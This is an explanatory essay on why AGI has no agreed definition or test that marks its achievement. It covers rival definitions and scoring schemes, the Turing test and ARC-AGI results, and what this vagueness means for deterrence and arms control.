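# Why there is no agreed moment at which AGI has been achieved, and what that means for deterrence and arms control

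## What AGI means and what a milestone requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or recommending films. Several leading AI companies have declared AGI their goal, but researchers dispute what the term means, and there is no accepted test for determining when it has been reached. Company heads and government officials nevertheless often speak of reaching it as if it were an event with a date.

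This question was academic while machines were far from human ability. By December 2026 the strongest public models work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In the same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Yet when the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own office, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. People can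 use these results to argue either that AGI is here or that it is not. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its model Astra, while Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions it arrived several years ago.

### From a paper on war to a company charter

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which examines how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would affect the balance between armed states. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, defined AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He cared whether a machine could replace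 a person in work such as running a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle, and did not require it to be conscious. He also thought AI would probably develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

Gubrud's phrase went largely unnoticed, and others invented it again. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they feared that their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel preferred it to "strong AI", which philosophers already used for a thesis about whether computers have minds, and he liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ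 tests are supposed to measure. He acknowledged that the new name was flawed, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea what intelligence means.

For some years, mainly a small community of researchers used the term AGI, and they knew they had no criterion for success. At their 2010 conference, Rohrer said in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that when outsiders asked AGI researchers how they would know they had succeeded, their collective answer had to be "we don't yet know". Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), however, concluded that human-level AGI might be fairly straightforward to recognise, for example if a machine passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, or if a robot graduated from university. He expected the controversy to be about partial progress.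 Machines have since passed versions of the Turing test, but people still disagree about the end point as well as partial progress.

The best-known corporate definition is in OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on what a system can do in the labour market, whereas an earlier one by Goertzel required some degree of self-understanding and self-control. Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term, finds that definitions overall have shifted in the same way, towards the measurable and practical.

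The Charter wording is less measurable than it looks because it does not specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have, whether "most" work means most occupations, hours or wages, or whether systems must actually do the work or only be capable of it. OpenAI has not made the wording more precise since. On another page the company describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), its chief executive's April 2026 restatement of the mission, does not define AGI.

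The Charter also contains an early attempt to attach a consequence to AGI. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise therefore takes effect on a forecast rather than an achievement. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, which would have to settle whose forecast counts.

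### Generality, level and superintelligence

Discussions of AGI often conflate a system's generality, meaning how many kinds of task it can do, with its level, meaning how well it does each of them. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that AGI arrived with those early models because they were general, which is all the name requires.

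Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) argue in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet good enough to count as AGI. They use a grid that separates narrow systems from general ones and ranks each by performance. The "Emerging" level is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most non-physical tasks. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Emerging. They thought that Competent came closest to many earlier ideas of AGI, and they matched the definition in OpenAI's Charter to Virtuoso, two levels higher.

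A system's level depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100, and no better than an unskilled person on the other 40. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging if it means nine tasks in ten. Current models have this kind of uneven ability, which researchers call a jagged profile, so the choice of threshold can affect how they are classified.

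Generality comes in degrees as well. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a mathematical measure of it. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the DeepMind grid for having only two columns and proposed five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Anyone defining AGI therefore has to choose how much performance and how much generality to require.

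Superintelligence (ASI), a higher level of ability than AGI, is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The pioneers of the field expected AGI to become superintelligence in time because they saw nothing special about the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". People mix the two terms up. Agüera y Arcas complains that many who now say AGI mean superintelligence, and *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, uses the terms as synonyms. An executive order of September 2026 added to the confusion by telling US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. If a government warned a rival against building "AGI", the rival would have to guess whether it meant a system about as able as a competent professional or one beyond all human ability.

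### Five requirements

A milestone is an event that the parties can recognise when it happens and to which they attach consequences. In a building contract, for example, the parties write down what counts as a finished house, a surveyor inspects the work against that description, and a named person, often the architect, certifies completion. The buyer can send in a second surveyor. Once the certificate is issued, a payment falls due. The arrangement needs all five parts: a definition, a test, someone entitled to declare completion, evidence that others can check, and consequences.

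The definition has to exclude something because, as Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed". The test turns the definition into a procedure whose result competent people would agree on. The parties have to fix the test beforehand; otherwise, whoever makes the claim can pick the tasks after seeing the scores. Someone also needs the right to declare that the milestone has been reached. A company that profits from the verdict may be correct, but its certificate carries less weight, like a safety standard that a firm has written for itself. No certificate is enough between parties that distrust each other, so outsiders need evidence they can examine themselves. People care about these four requirements because of the fifth, the consequences, which also give them a reason to bend the other four.

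Aguilera Briones scores definitions of AGI on their technical merits, and separately records who wrote them, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who may revise the definition. The scores are one person's judgement and have not yet been independently tested. Separating the two is still useful, because even a perfectly precise definition can leave the verdict to a party with a stake in it.

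Many useful terms meet none of these requirements. Aguilera Briones concedes that people who only need a shared vocabulary can live with vagueness, and a rule meant to trigger early precautions can still work despite some false alarms. Goertzel could use the term in a book title without having a test for it. Vagueness becomes a problem when a payment, a legal right or a military response depends on whether AGI has been achieved.

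The standard comparison is with the atomic bomb. *AGI is not a milestone*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AGI does not qualify as one because it lacks two properties that made the bomb a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it. The first is observability, since nobody can doubt after an explosion that the device works. The second is immediate impact, since the bomb contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and then reordered world politics. Outsiders can detect an explosion even without cooperation. After North Korea's test in 2006, instruments abroad registered a tremor of magnitude 4.0 to 4.2, which implied a yield of only 0.5 to 0.9 kilotons, against 19 for the first American test and 60 for the first French one. Some commentators wondered whether the explosion had been nuclear, but measurements of radioactive traces confirmed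 that it was, according to *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?*.

The nuclear threshold is not entirely clear either. The first nuclear weapon used in war was of a type that its builders had never test-exploded, and Mian (2016) infers from this that a state could make a bomb without a test. *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans 2010) describes how analysts who once dated a state's nuclear status from its first test have increasingly looked instead at whether it has accumulated a "significant quantity" of fissile material, roughly what one bomb requires. There is also a long grey zone before any explosion. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton) quotes American officials who described Iran as a "threshold state", without a weapon but with uranium enriched to 60 per cent and the means to go further if its leaders chose. Even in the grey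 zone, though, inspectors can measure how much uranium a state has and how enriched it is, and two inspectors will get the same answer.

### Why deterrence and arms control lean on events

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that makes the act not worth doing. The rival has to know which act will trigger the response and believe that nothing will happen if it refrains. A state that announces such a trigger has drawn a red line. Red lines work best when both sides can see the act, such as troops crossing a border or a missile leaving its silo. If they cannot see it, the threatening state may strike too early or fail to respond after the line has been crossed. The rival may keep going because it thinks it has not reached the line, or speed up because it concludes that an attack is coming whatever it does.

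Visible events can also change the decisions of states that nobody was threatening. The US National Academies, in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), noted that a nuclear test may change other countries' decisions about weapons if they detect it. Gubrud gives the example of the United States, which mobilised for an all-out arms race after the first Soviet bomb exploded in 1949.

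Arms control is agreement between states, often hostile ones, to limit or ban certain weapons or activities, or to open them to inspection. Since neither side takes the other's word, negotiators tend to settle on things that outsiders can detect, even when other things worry them more. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The later test-ban treaty also depends on explosions, which monitoring networks can detect. States that accept it give up nuclear explosions, but *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Academies report, stresses that they remain free to maintain and even expand their nuclear capabilities by other means. The report also quantifies how reliable monitoring is, using "high confidence" to mean detecting, identifying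 or characterising at least 90 per cent of explosions above a given yield.

AGI has now become an object of this kind of rivalry, and the policy research organisation RAND has published a collection on it by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Gubrud had fitted AGI into Cold War theory from the start. Strategists of that period called an arms race stable if surging ahead brought no significant advantage, and a crisis stable if moving first brought none. Gubrud argued that fully automated arms production would upset both conditions, because a state that started its build-up early, and perhaps in secret, could gain a decisive lead. For a remedy, he looked for something that foreign monitors could see, and settled on the mass of weapons and the facilities for producing them. He did not propose a treaty that would take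 effect when AGI arrived.

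## Definitions that give different verdicts on the same system

AGI has many definitions that measure different things, so one system can meet some and fail others. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat AGI as a milestone. More evidence about the system may not settle a disagreement between people who use different definitions.

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by what each one counts as the achievement: performance on tasks, the replacement of human workers, a profile of mental abilities, efficiency in learning new skills, or a place on a scale of levels. A sixth group of writers declines to set any threshold. *AGI is not a milestone* uses only three groups, according to whether a definition concerns a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in controlled tests.

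### What the definitions count

Most popular definitions of AGI are based on performance on tasks. Legg and Goertzel popularized one among computer scientists, which defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) specifies both by defining AGI as the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Current models already exceed people in many respects, so the first system to meet this standard will already be superhuman at many tasks.

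Definitions of AGI have come to cover fewer tasks. Gubrud's 1997 definition included running a factory. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions dropped physical work when it became clear that robots would go on struggling to fold laundry and turn doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The same machine can therefore fail the original definition and pass a recent one.

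The leading economic definition, in OpenAI's Charter, requires AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". *agi (disambiguation)* quotes an earlier "employment test", proposed by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's test gives a percentage, while the Charter's definition is either met or not. Even people who use the Charter's wording can disagree about whether a particular model meets it. The policy analyst Dean Ball claimed around the end of 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, rejected the claim in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

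Narayanan and Kapoor object that the Charter's criterion is "a property of the state of the world" rather than of an AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They argue that society should not and will not allow this, so no AI can do the whole job, however able it is. On this reading, a change in the law could make a system AGI, or stop it from being AGI, with no change to its software. What counts as "most economically valuable work" may also change from year to year, because as machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to other tasks.

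Defenders of economic definitions can fix some of these problems. Morris and colleagues want any definition to concern what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, since deployment depends on legal and social hurdles as well as ability. Forecasters sometimes also fix the date, defining AGI as AI that could automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can simulate the working world convincingly enough to find out in advance what a system could do. Trials on real office tasks, such as Epoch AI's, do provide some evidence, so the objection is too strong if it means that only deployment counts. But a trial in one office covers very little of the economy, and the objection is a good reason not to expect a laboratory test to settle whether a system meets the Charter's wording.

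François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can reach high skill at almost any task with enough training data. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns limited experience into ability at tasks it was not prepared for. Two programs that play a game equally well would get the same score on a performance test, but Chollet would rate one that learned from a hundred games above one that needed ten million. His ARC-AGI benchmarks test this kind of efficiency with visual puzzles that people find easy. Aguilera Briones notes the worry that they may measure only a knack for that class of puzzle.

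The language models of September 2023 ranked only as Emerging on the DeepMind grid, the leading scale of levels, because they reached the Competent level on some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but not on most, including mathematics and questions of fact. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish each model's mix of levels. The grid can accommodate many rival definitions by giving each its own level, but Morris and colleagues do not say which level should carry a legal or military consequence. The grid also lacks a test. They describe the requirements for a suitable set of benchmark tasks but leave others to build it, so their own placements of systems are approximate.

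### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical score to replace such judgements. Its 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The paper defines an AGI as a system that equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and the level of each. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of studies of which mental test scores rise and fall together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, a small number of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Almost all major individual intelligence tests now follow this theory.

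The paper gives ten broad abilities a weight of 10 per cent each. It divides each ability into narrower ones and adapts tests designed for people, such as a card-sorting test in which the subject has to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". A system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI. The table shows the points that GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned. OpenAI released these models in 2023 and 2025, so the scores are now dated.

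| Ability (10 points each) | Typical tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning a trip, inferring a rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
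| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Solving a maze, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In "A Definition of AGI", GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The paper caps each ability at ten points, so further progress in a strong area adds nothing. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would earn the same ten points for mathematics as GPT-5 did. The cap is deliberate, because the score is meant to measure human-level breadth and not economic value. The paper rejects profit as a criterion because a narrow technology such as the iPhone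 can also earn billions.

"A Definition of AGI" weights every area equally to favour breadth, but acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 66 per cent, while doubling the three kinds of memory instead would lower it to 50. The examples are specific to English. A score of 100 represents mastery of every area tested, which is more than most people with a degree could manage, so the standard is higher than the term "well-educated adult" suggests.

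The test results also depend on the grader's judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, illustrate them with examples and let anyone assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exact questions, and they advise examiners to rephrase questions to detect such training. But they expect different people to arrive at different scores. A reader can decide whether a grader has been reasonable, but two governments that distrust each other would find it harder to agree on that.

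In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no official score for any later model. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, when running in an "agentic harness", software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Todd doubted that it would reach 100 per cent on every ability. He also doubted that 100 per cent would be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to test.

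The harness Todd mentions raises the question of whether an examiner is testing the model alone or the model with its tools. A model that cannot form new memories can still keep notes in a file and read them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality, partly because they become inefficient and unreliable when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. An employer might not care how an assistant recalls last week's meeting, as long as it does. The same product may therefore count as having long-term memory under an economic definition but not under a psychometric one.

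A second criterion comes from psychology. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology means a correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in their scores. Krakauer made the same calculation for language models, using four common benchmarks. The factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models for reasoning. By this measure, AI became less general as it became more able, though it remained above the usual human range. The later group contained only four models, so the size of the fall is very uncertain.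 And because a correlation describes a group of models, it cannot show that any one of them is AGI.

### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

Suppose that a future system scores 100 per cent in nine of the ten domains and 0 in long-term memory storage. There are at least three natural ways to combine the scores. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by ten, which gives 90 per cent. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, which gives zero because one of the scores is zero. The minimum is the lowest score, which is also zero. If a treaty or contract set the bar for AGI at 85 per cent, this system would pass under the arithmetic mean and fail under the other two methods.

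It helps to compare it with two slightly different systems.

| Scores in the ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in nine, 0% in memory storage | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% in nine, 1% in memory storage | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| 90% in all ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, so a system that forgets everything can get the same score as one that is good at everything. The geometric mean separates the two but changes sharply near zero, where raising the memory score by one percentage point lifts the total from 0 to 63. The minimum rises only when the weakest domain improves.

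Hendrycks and colleagues, who use the arithmetic mean, give almost the same example. They write that a system scoring 90 per cent with no memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia" that severely limits it, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Their own threshold of 100 per cent avoids the problem, because no domain can exceed 100 and the average can only reach it with full marks in every domain. All three rules give the same verdict on such a system. The choice of rule matters when someone sets a lower threshold or reads 57 per cent as "more than halfway to AGI".

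Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and proposes a stricter score. The score is an average over a continuous range of means, from the arithmetic, in which high scores can offset low ones, through the geometric to the harmonic, in which low scores sharply reduce the result. For GPT-5, the arithmetic mean is 58 per cent (Fourati uses this total instead of 57), the geometric mean is 16, the harmonic mean is 0, and the combined score is 24. GPT-4's combined score is 7.

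Fourati's figure of 16 per cent depends on the value used in place of zero. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is also zero. Fourati gets a positive number by replacing every zero with one millionth. Using one thousandth instead would give about 31 per cent, and GPT-5's behaviour provides no basis for choosing between the two. Fourati argues persuasively that a plain average hides serious failures, but the replacement adds another arbitrary choice.

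### One claim, six answers

Aguilera Briones tested a single claim against all the families of definitions to show how much the choice of definition matters. The claim, a composite of arguments common between 2023 and 2025, is that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. The framework used, DAF-AGI (2026), first grades a leading example of each family as high, partial or low on five criteria, including whether it yields a usable test, requires breadth, and specifies which people the machine has to match.

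The claim held only under the performance family of definitions, and only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. It failed under the psychometric family, because Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match a well-educated adult across the whole profile. It also failed under Chollet's criterion, because the systems did poorly on unfamiliar puzzles. On the DeepMind scale, they rated as Emerging. The economic family could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing workers on a broad scale, and the writers who reject any threshold would not answer yes or no. The performance family also had the worst grades, with low marks on four of five points, mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose both the tasks and the people used for comparison.

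Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, worded the claim and did all the scoring, and also designed the paper's one check, which groups the definitions differently and which the paper acknowledges is not an independent test. The claim's wording partly determined the outcome, because a claim about "many individual cognitive tasks" nearly restates the performance definition, which accepts it. The exercise is most useful for showing that "better than a well-educated adult" is ambiguous. It can mean better at some tasks or at least as good at all of them, and people who use the phrase seldom say which. The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems might receive different ones.

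A supporter of the claim could answer that the stricter definitions require the wrong things. On this view, if a system can already do most of an educated person's job, it should not matter that it cannot solve contrived puzzles or remember as people do. Aguilera Briones accepts that this argument has force, but notes that it gives a reason to prefer one definition to another and adds no evidence about the system. People with a stake in the answer will therefore want a say in which definition is chosen.

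### Which tasks and which people

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker names a distribution of tasks. A distribution is a set of tasks and how often each comes up, like the mix of questions in an exam. Majumdar defines AGI by nine conditions, including success on a high proportion of tasks, benefit from earlier experience and robustness to small changes, and all nine refer to such a distribution. The speaker also has to state the measure of success and how much time, computing power and other resources the system may use.

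The central theorem states that a system can be AGI under one mix and not under another. Its proof is short. Take a system that does better on task A than on task B. Let one exam consist entirely of A and another entirely of B, and put the pass mark between the two scores. The system passes one exam and fails the other. (The proof looks only at the level of performance, although Majumdar's definition also requires, for instance, that access to tools improves the results. A suitable choice of system would probably close this gap.)

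The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. Nobody would accept an exam with a single task as a test of general intelligence. The theorem establishes that some pair of exams give different verdicts on some system, but not whether two broad and sensible exams would. That is an empirical question, and for jagged systems the answer is often yes. An exam weighted towards mathematics would have ranked GPT-5 very differently from one weighted towards remembering last week's work.

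Majumdar's second result is that if a system fails any task, shifting enough of the exam's weight onto that task will make the system fail the exam. Suppose that an exam has 1,000 tasks and permits 50 failures. If a system fails 49, a hostile examiner only has to swap two tasks that it passes for two that it fails. If it fails 10, the examiner has to swap 41. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes are enough, but the proof gives the failed task a weight greater than the exam's permitted failure rate. Very small changes can reverse the verdict only for systems that are already close to the pass mark.

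Another of Majumdar's theorems supports the opposing view. For a fixed list of tasks, a system's average score under the least favourable mix equals its score on its weakest task, which is the minimum rule again. A system that does well on every task therefore passes whatever the mix, and one that does badly on every task always fails. Any agreed list of tasks thus gives a notion of AGI that is independent of the distribution, though an extremely demanding one, so Majumdar's conclusion that no such notion exists is too strong.

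The meaning of "human-level" is just as unsettled. Majumdar observes that people differ widely in their education, culture and access to tools, and that there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. The median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in the field and the best person alive would each set a different bar. The DeepMind scale compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English is measured against that of people fluent in English. This choice alone can change the verdict. A chess program that beats 70 per cent of all adults, most of whom rarely play, may still lose to the typical member of a chess club. The conditions matter too, since a person does better with an hour and a search engine than with five minutes and a pencil. Unless a definition states whom the system has to match and under what conditions, two examiners can correctly reach different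 verdicts on the same performance.

### Vague terms with clear cases

The term AGI is still meaningful because, like most useful words, it has clear cases despite its vague boundary. No particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are plainly bald. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes AGI as "a fuzzy cloud" and expects that talk of reaching it will one day seem misguided, but she also says that vagueness is not always a problem. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI. A system that equalled good professionals at every kind of mental work, learned new jobs as quickly as they do and remembered what it had learned would satisfy every family of definitions that sets a threshold short of superhuman ability.

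The comparison with baldness is limited because baldness varies mainly along one scale, while the families of AGI definitions use different scales. A system can be far past the line on one scale and far short of it on another, so it is not borderline in the ordinary sense. Aguilera Briones relates this to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, terms from politics, art and morality that competent people keep disputing because applying them also involves passing judgement. "Intelligent" is partly a word of praise, so more data may not lead people to agree on when it applies.

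A system is a clear case when the different scales agree on it. The best models of late 2026 are not clear cases, because they produce famous proofs but fall short at office work. Parties who wanted to avoid the dispute could agree to wait until a system passes on every scale. They would then have no agreed response to any earlier system, including one already superhuman in the abilities they feared most.

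## Tests that machines passed without settling the question

Since 1950, researchers have proposed many tests that a machine should be able to pass only if it has general intelligence. Machines have now passed several of them, and people still disagree about whether AGI exists. Aguilera Briones finds that each time, a machine does something new, few dispute what it did, and researchers discover that they have no shared rule for judging whether it shows general intelligence.

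Computers passed an early test when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, says in its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that this victory did not herald AGI. He also recalls a checklist for AGI that included a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to work out what "it" means. Language models now get almost all of these sentences right. Burnham thinks this marked a real advance, because people could at last talk to a computer, but it was only one item on the list and did not transform the world overnight.

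### The Turing test

The best-known test is the "imitation game", which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing considered this a very general measure because the interrogator can ask about almost any subject.

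In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first robust evidence of a machine passing this three-party version. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from an online platform. Each took part in eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. In each round, the interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time.

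Over 1,023 games, interrogators who had to tell a machine from a real person chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 56 per cent, which was not significantly different from chance. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23 per cent, which shows that the interrogators were paying enough attention to recognise a weak machine.

The two successful models had instructions to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short replies and leaves out full stops. When Jones and Bergen told the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36 per cent and Llama's to 38. One could object that the people who wrote the character deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that a developer could train a model to behave this way without instructions, and that simple tricks alone cannot beat a real person in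 a direct comparison.

A more serious objection is that the interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. One of the most reliable reasons for a verdict was that the witness did not know something, and the character's instructions accordingly told the model that it did "not have expansive world knowledge". A machine that knows far more than any person has to hide this to pass, so the test can penalise the ability it was supposed to detect. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is fundamentally one of "humanlikeness", and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive.

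Turing also left some rules open. He suggested five minutes of questioning but did not specify whether the interrogators should be experts or what reward they should get for being right. Jones and Bergen followed the most common reading and suggest that longer games, expert interrogators or cash rewards might give a different result. Anyone who disputes the 2025 result can therefore ask for a stricter version without contradicting Turing. At the start of 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed replacing the test with a "Turing-AGI Test" because, as he argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the original cannot reliably detect AGI.

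### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles so that knowledge would not help solve them. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, gives a few examples of coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Language models did badly for years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024 using a very large amount of computing power.

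The second version, released in 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. People take about five minutes to solve each one, and the designers tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained volunteers to make sure people could solve them all. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 public competition scored 24 per cent.

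ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan how to win. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so one that wins by trying everything will score poorly. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, drawn from roughly 500 members of the public.

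At first, the best language models could hardly play. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in the summer of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Each figure is Astra's best result in that setup, and the two come from different "reasoning effort" settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

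| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard setup and maximum effort. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

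### Why the setup changes the score

OpenAI had found the reason in July, when it investigated Sol's poor results. A language model normally writes out private reasoning before each reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup threw this reasoning away after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part, including the earliest moves.

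OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the reasoning and using "compaction", which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With no change to the model itself, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later found an even larger gap in points.

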